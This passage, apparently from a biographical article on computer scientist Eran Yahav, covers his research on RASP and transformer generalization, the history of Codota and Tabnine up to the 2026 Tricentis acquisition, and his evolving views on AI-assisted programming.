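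Even where the size was right, training usually found a different solution from the program's. Weiss and colleagues checked eight tasks, and the attention patterns fully matched the program in only one, counting symbols with a start marker in the input. For reversal, the second layer matched `flip`, but the first gave extra weight to the last position, while the program spreads weight evenly. On three harder tasks, they also trained transformers to copy the programs' attention patterns. These transformers scored over 99 percent, which is good evidence that a transformer can carry out the programs, although the researchers had supplied the solution in these cases.

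### Whether training finds the short program

The main objection to using RASP to predict what transformers learn is that the language is, as *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) puts it, "more about expressivity than learnability". According to the paper, a small transformer might find a short program by chance, but a large one is likely to begin training as a chaotic mixture of many computations. If so, knowing that a task has a short RASP program would not help much in predicting how easily a large transformer learns it.

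Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, had already called RASP "too expressive" and proposed a restricted version, RASP-L. RASP-L uses only small whole numbers, and its programs can compare positions or move to the next or previous one but cannot do other arithmetic with them. The reversal program breaks this rule by subtracting each position from the length. A transformer can do that subtraction, but weights that work for 20 positions may not work for 50.

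They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. They could write such programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers handled longer inputs on all four. They knew of no short program for addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) or copying a string with repeated symbols, and transformers failed on longer inputs for these tasks. On addition and parity, the transformers did no better than chance once inputs were five symbols longer than in training.

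This could be hindsight, because a task counted as hard when the researchers couldn't think of a short program for it. They got better evidence by changing the hard tasks so that short programs existed. For addition, they had the transformer write sums from the last digit to the first, with labels to match up the digits. Most runs then added 50-digit numbers correctly after training on numbers of just over 40 digits. A similar change worked for parity, where the transformer wrote down a running result. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also improved results on longer inputs, by training transformers to repeat the same layers as often as the problem requires.

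Another descendant, C-RASP, limits programs largely to counting positions and comparing the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that transformers generalize to longer inputs than they were trained on for any task with a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for transformers of the kind used in language models, but notes that such guarantees assume an idealized form of learning. Real training may not match this ideal, so the proof only partly answers the objection.

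The most direct test so far is by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translated trained transformers into programs in a RASP dialect, then removed every part that made little difference to the output. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character, this cut 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program counts each character and picks the one with the largest count, much as a person would write it. They called an extraction successful if the program gave the same answers as the transformer on at least 90 percent of inputs.

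Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The transformers handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and failed on three, and Huang and colleagues could extract short programs for all eight but none of the three. They could also extract programs for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which the transformers handled longer inputs, and for none of the three on which the transformers failed. So training does sometimes find short programs, and it seems to do so mainly when the transformer has learned a rule that holds at any length. The five failures among the 14 languages are harder to interpret, because the extraction method relies on a simplification of the network that doesn't always hold. The transformers were also small and trained on one task each, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would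 reduce to a simple program.

Other researchers now use RASP and its descendants. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs into transformers, which gives interpretability researchers networks whose algorithms they already know. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends C-RASP to study whether transformers can check plans. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) applies program synthesis and verification, which Yahav researched at IBM, to C-RASP. No algorithm can do the verification for every C-RASP program, so the paper's method translates the programs into Lustre, an established language with its own verification tools.

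### Graph networks and layer normalization

Yahav also studied the limits of other network designs with Uri Alon, the first author of code2vec, and Shaked Brody, a co-author of code2seq. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2021), by Alon and Yahav, is about networks that pass information along the links of a graph, and how they lose some of it when too much has to fit into one vector. All three wrote *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2022), on how well such networks can choose which neighbors matter to a given node, and *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023), on how rescaling the numbers inside a transformer affects its attention. Yahav and Daniel Glickman also released *Diffusing Graph Attention* in 2023. The latest entries CSAuthors.net lists for Yahav are the journal version of the automata work and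 a correction to it, both dated 2024.

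## Codota, Tabnine and his public views on AI in programming, 2013 to 2026

For most of his years at the Technion, Yahav also ran the technical side of a company he founded with Dror Weiss, an old friend from his military service, which they named Codota. Yahav told The Changelog that when he showed Weiss some early work on generating code, Weiss called it the future. They decided to try to turn it into a product, although academic research was a long way from practical software. They started out in coffee shops, with Weiss as chief executive and Yahav as chief technology officer (CTO).

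Press accounts, including CTech's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine*, date Codota's founding to 2013, while Yahav remembers starting around 2014. Codota supplied the training code for SLANG, which was published in 2014, so the earlier date fits slightly better. The founders experimented for a couple of years before looking for investors, and raised their first $2 million in 2017.

### From code search to completion

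The prototype Yahav showed Weiss was more like a search engine than a coding assistant. It used a model trained on a large body of code. When a programmer entered a fragment of a program, it returned a larger program containing that fragment. It could also have continued a program from its first three lines, but this wasn't its main purpose. By 2021, Yahav said, the product had become "totally unrecognizable", though some of the core technology survived.

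Codota released AI code completion for Java in June 2018. That same year Jacob Jackson, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, created TabNine, a completion tool that worked in many more programming languages. Codota, which grew out of Yahav's research, bought TabNine in December 2019. For its main product, it replaced its own way of generating code with TabNine's, which used a large language model. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Radio, Yahav said academic methods often don't carry over to commercial products, partly because researchers may accept ten times the delay for 10 percent more accuracy, a trade-off that usually doesn't work in a commercial product. He also said that research makes up at most 20 percent of a finished product.

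In May 2021 Codota renamed itself Tabnine. By then its tool predicted the rest of a line or the next few lines from the code already in the editor, and the programmer accepted a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Each editor had only a thin plugin, while the main engine ran as a separate program on the programmer's own machine. The code stayed on that machine unless the user chose otherwise. Teams could also have Tabnine train a model on their own code so that its suggestions matched their coding habits.

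### Copilot and the turn to large companies

In 2021, Microsoft's GitHub launched Copilot, which used a model from OpenAI and did much the same job as Tabnine with far more money behind it. Yahav said he felt validated, because people had told him and Weiss that nobody would use such a tool. He also said Tabnine led the market in users, with millions of people using it daily. That figure was probably too high, since Tabnine passed one million users only in April 2022. Tabnine reported more than one million monthly users in May 2023 and again in January 2026, so either its audience had grown little or it had stopped updating the number.

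At the end of 2021 Tabnine had about 40 employees, most of them engineers, and no salespeople. It relied on programmers to bring the tool into their companies. In May 2023 it appointed its first chief revenue officer, Shane Owenby, and made Gus Robertson, a former chief executive of the software company NGINX, its executive chairman. It added a chat assistant in June and raised $25 million in November. In the 2024 Stack Overflow podcast interview *Even high-quality code can lead to tech debt*, Yahav said that the company had focused on large organizations for the past year or so. He guessed that about a hundred of them were customers, but said he didn't know.

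In February 2025 Tabnine laid off 15 of its 80 employees, six of them in Israel and the rest in the United States. Most worked in marketing, according to CTech's *Tabnine cuts 18% of workforce in restructuring effort*. The company said it was seeking more focus and efficiency, and expected strong growth in revenue from large customers. It raised another $8 million that April. In a September release from Tabnine, Yahav said the middle of the market was "quickly becoming commoditized", so Tabnine would concentrate on customers with complicated software and strict security rules. Some of these customers, such as those in defense, run their tools on networks with no outside connection.

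### The Enterprise Context Engine

Tabnine's main offering to these customers was the Enterprise Context Engine. Yahav called a language model without knowledge of a company's private software an "ignorant genius", even though it may contain a great deal of information about programming in general. Suppose a company needs a button that updates employees' details. A general chatbot may write a good new service for this, although the company already has one. Yahav counts the duplicate as technical debt, work that someone will have to deal with later, even if the code is excellent.

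The usual remedy is to search the company's code and documents for passages similar to the request and give them to the model. This often works for answering questions, but similar wording doesn't show which service depends on which. The Context Engine therefore combines similarity search with a graph:

1. It collects code, documentation, tickets and descriptions of the company's systems, and updates them continuously.
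2. It turns pieces of code into vectors, much as code2vec did, so that it can find similar pieces quickly.
3. It adds links between related items, for example from a function call to the place that defines the function, or from one class to another that inherits from it.
4. When an agent starts a task, the engine supplies the relevant parts of this model, including what else a proposed change might affect.
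5. It checks the agent's output against the company's rules.

The third step relies on static analysis, which Yahav has studied since his doctorate. In Java, for instance, Tabnine works out what inputs a library's functions expect even when it has only the compiled library. Yahav's early tools were meant to prove that a program met its specification, while the Context Engine gives better information to a language model that can still make mistakes.

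People still have to decide what the engine should learn from. Yahav said that customers often begin by offering all 30 million lines of their code, then realize that 27 million are old code that nobody should imitate. Tabnine also extracts rules from a company's past work and shows them to that company's engineers. A rule might require that a project serve files only from Google's cloud storage. An automatic review agent, which Tabnine launched in October 2024, enforces the rules the engineers approve.

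In November 2025 Tabnine introduced coding agents that use the engine to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, such as refactoring and debugging. Because they look up a company's code and rules as they work, they can adapt to changes without retraining, unlike the customized models of 2021. Early in 2026 Tabnine began selling the engine separately from its own assistant, as SD Times reported. According to Tabnine's *Context Engine Pricing*, the engine also works with the rival tools Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

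The performance figures come from the companies selling the engine. Tricentis (2026), which bought Tabnine, said customers had reported up to twice the accuracy, up to 80 percent lower use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and up to 50 percent faster completion of complex tasks. TechIntelPro attributes the same three figures to Tabnine's internal benchmarks, so it isn't clear who measured them. All three are "up to" figures, so they describe the best results rather than typical ones.

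### The sale to Tricentis

Tricentis, an American software-testing company, announced the purchase on July 30, 2026. It planned to build the Context Engine into its own platform, where AI agents test other companies' software. Existing Tabnine customers keep their support, but Tabnine no longer accepts new ones, according to DevTools Review's *Cody vs Tabnine (2026)* (2026).

The companies didn't disclose the price. CTech put it at tens of millions of dollars and said Tabnine had raised $55 million. That total is probably out of date, because Elaia, one of the investors, gives the same figure on its *Tabnine* page as the total after the November 2023 round, and Tabnine reported $65 million after the 2025 round. If CTech's estimate of the price is right, the investors as a group made a modest return at best and may have lost money.

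Yahav was co-chief executive by the time of the sale. Tabnine called him CTO in its release of November 5, 2025, and co-CEO in one of January 6, 2026, so he probably became co-CEO around the end of 2025. He shared the role with Weiss and remained CTO, according to *Tabnine*, a 2026 interview in Pulse 2.0. In its announcement, Tricentis quoted Weiss as chief executive and didn't mention Yahav. The Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Prof. Eran Yahav on Tabnine's Acquisition* (2026), published a week later, doesn't give him a position at Tricentis either, so it is unclear whether he has one.

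### His views in 2021

In an interview published by The Changelog on December 17, 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Yahav argued that programming is mostly discovering the specification. He said people rarely know exactly what they want until they have written something, run it and seen that it isn't right. He therefore doubted that AI would replace programmers. "That's not going to happen exactly," he said, because deciding what the program should do is harder than knowing how to write it in Python.

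The same argument led him to prefer short completions. A function's name doesn't contain enough information to determine the whole function. If the name indicates only that the function uploads a file, the tool has to guess how long to wait for a reply and what to do if the upload fails. A programmer can judge one suggested line at a glance, but 30 lines take effort to read and may contain a subtle bug. So Tabnine usually offered suggestions line by line, even when its model had predicted a longer passage. Tabnine had also tried showing five complete snippets in a panel beside the code. Yahav expected this to amaze people, but users hated it because they had to stop work and compare the snippets.

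Yahav was cautious about copyright at Tabnine but relaxed about what others did. Tabnine trained its general model only on code under four permissive licenses, which allow almost any reuse. It left out code under the GPL, such as the Linux kernel, because that license requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code too. Yahav said that the company hadn't known what the law would allow and didn't want to worry about it. He also thought that ten predicted words could hardly count as copying from Linux, but that ten lines reproduced exactly would be hard to defend.

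When the hosts suggested that someone would sue Microsoft over Copilot, Yahav disagreed: "I don't think there are going to be any lawsuits here." He added that he had no legal training. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot less than a year later, in November 2022.

### From completing lines to leading agents

Yahav's emphasis had changed by December 2023, when he gave a keynote, *Towards AI-Driven Software Development* (Yahav, 2023), at a software engineering conference in San Francisco. In the abstract, he asked how development would change once autonomous agents could handle some tasks. He listed context and trust among the main challenges.

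A year later he told Stack Overflow that agents would replace much of the low-level work of writing code. He didn't think this would make engineers unnecessary, since their job had always been to solve business problems with software. He thought how much to delegate depended on the risk. A programmer could probably build a simple web application without writing a line of code, but he wouldn't generate the code for a nuclear reactor from prompts. For similar reasons, he opposed sending students back to pencil and paper and instead wanted homework in which they judge AI-generated code.

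In the 2025 Software Engineering Radio interview, he described the change as one of delegation. Accepting a completion is a "micro delegation", in which the surrounding code serves as the specification and the programmer checks the result immediately. At the other extreme, someone describes a whole project in a paragraph and receives 30,000 lines of code. Nobody wants to read all of it, and the paragraph won't specify every detail. For Yahav, trust mainly means confidence that the code does what the user intended. One of his examples was a program meant to retrieve all employee records that returns only the first hundred because it never fetches the next page.

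He expected every engineer to lead a team of AI engineers with different specialties, a prediction he repeated to Pulse 2.0 in 2026. He also told the podcast's listeners that AI would definitely not replace them. He had recently begun asking Tabnine's chat for almost every edit, even single lines he knew how to write, which he said was "against my better judgment in a sense".

Tabnine loosened its policy on licenses as outside models improved. It kept a model trained only on permissively licensed code, but it also offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose training data isn't restricted in this way. For these models, it compared the generated code with public code and warned the customer or blocked the suggestion if the two were too similar. This check can catch copied passages, but it doesn't address an objection Yahav had taken seriously in 2021, that training on some people's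 code might itself be unfair to them.

By 2026 Yahav had told Pulse 2.0 that large companies' attempts to adopt AI fail mainly because the AI lacks the information it needs, not because it lacks capability.

### How the predictions have held up

Yahav's preference for short completions has held up least well. Coding agents now write and change whole programs, and he gave it up himself before his company launched its own agents. His underlying point about specifications has held up better. When Software Engineering Radio asked how Tabnine could tell whether the test or the program was faulty, he answered that it couldn't without a further specification, and added that few people outside universities write them. An agent that can write both the program and the test still needs a way to determine which one matches what the user wants.

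Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *The Impact of Generative AI on Employment and Occupations* (2025) found that 95 percent of the Israeli high-tech workers it surveyed used generative AI daily or weekly. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Snapshot* (2026) reported a December 2025 survey in which 35 percent of Israeli high-tech companies had laid off staff in the previous six months because they were shrinking or closing teams. Only 5 percent named AI as a key reason for organization-wide layoffs, and in most of those cases it was secondary. The Authority later described total high-tech employment as broadly stable, with software companies cutting back while hardware companies hired.

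These figures support Yahav's view that AI would not simply replace programmers, at least so far. But they cover all kinds of high-tech workers, and a survey from December 2025 is already old given how quickly coding agents have improved. Companies may also cut jobs before AI can do them. Ynet's *The AI layoff tsunami* attributes many of the Israeli layoffs to executives' fear that AI will destroy their business. If one engineer can lead a team of agents, a company may also need fewer engineers, which Yahav's prediction does not rule out.

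His claim about trust has some outside support. ERP Today's *Context Becomes the Battleground* (2026) reports that practitioners' confidence in AI decisions about releasing software fell from 48 to 34 percent in a year. However, Stokel-Walker's *The end of manual code review?* (2026) reports that the chief executive of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, thinks manual code review could disappear within two years, with developers instead setting the limits within which agents work. This is close to Yahav's picture of the engineer as team leader, though it too is a forecast from someone who sells such tools.

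The claim that context matters more than capability is harder to accept. Agents need information about the software they are changing, but a more capable agent can find more of it by searching the code and running it. The published figures don't include a fair test, which would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the Context Engine, at companies that have no stake in the result.

Yahav also had a commercial interest in what he said. In 2021 he recommended short completions and permissive licenses while his company sold both, and in 2026 he named missing context as the central problem while it sold a product to supply it. This doesn't make him wrong, and he had raised context and trust in his keynote more than two years before that product went on sale separately. Still, his remarks against that interest deserve more weight, such as his warning to Software Engineering Radio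 that misleading the AI with poor sources is "actually not that hard".

Yahav does not seem to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or AI regulation. His remark to SD Times that "systems that do not understand their environment cannot operate safely inside it" was about agents working on a company's software.
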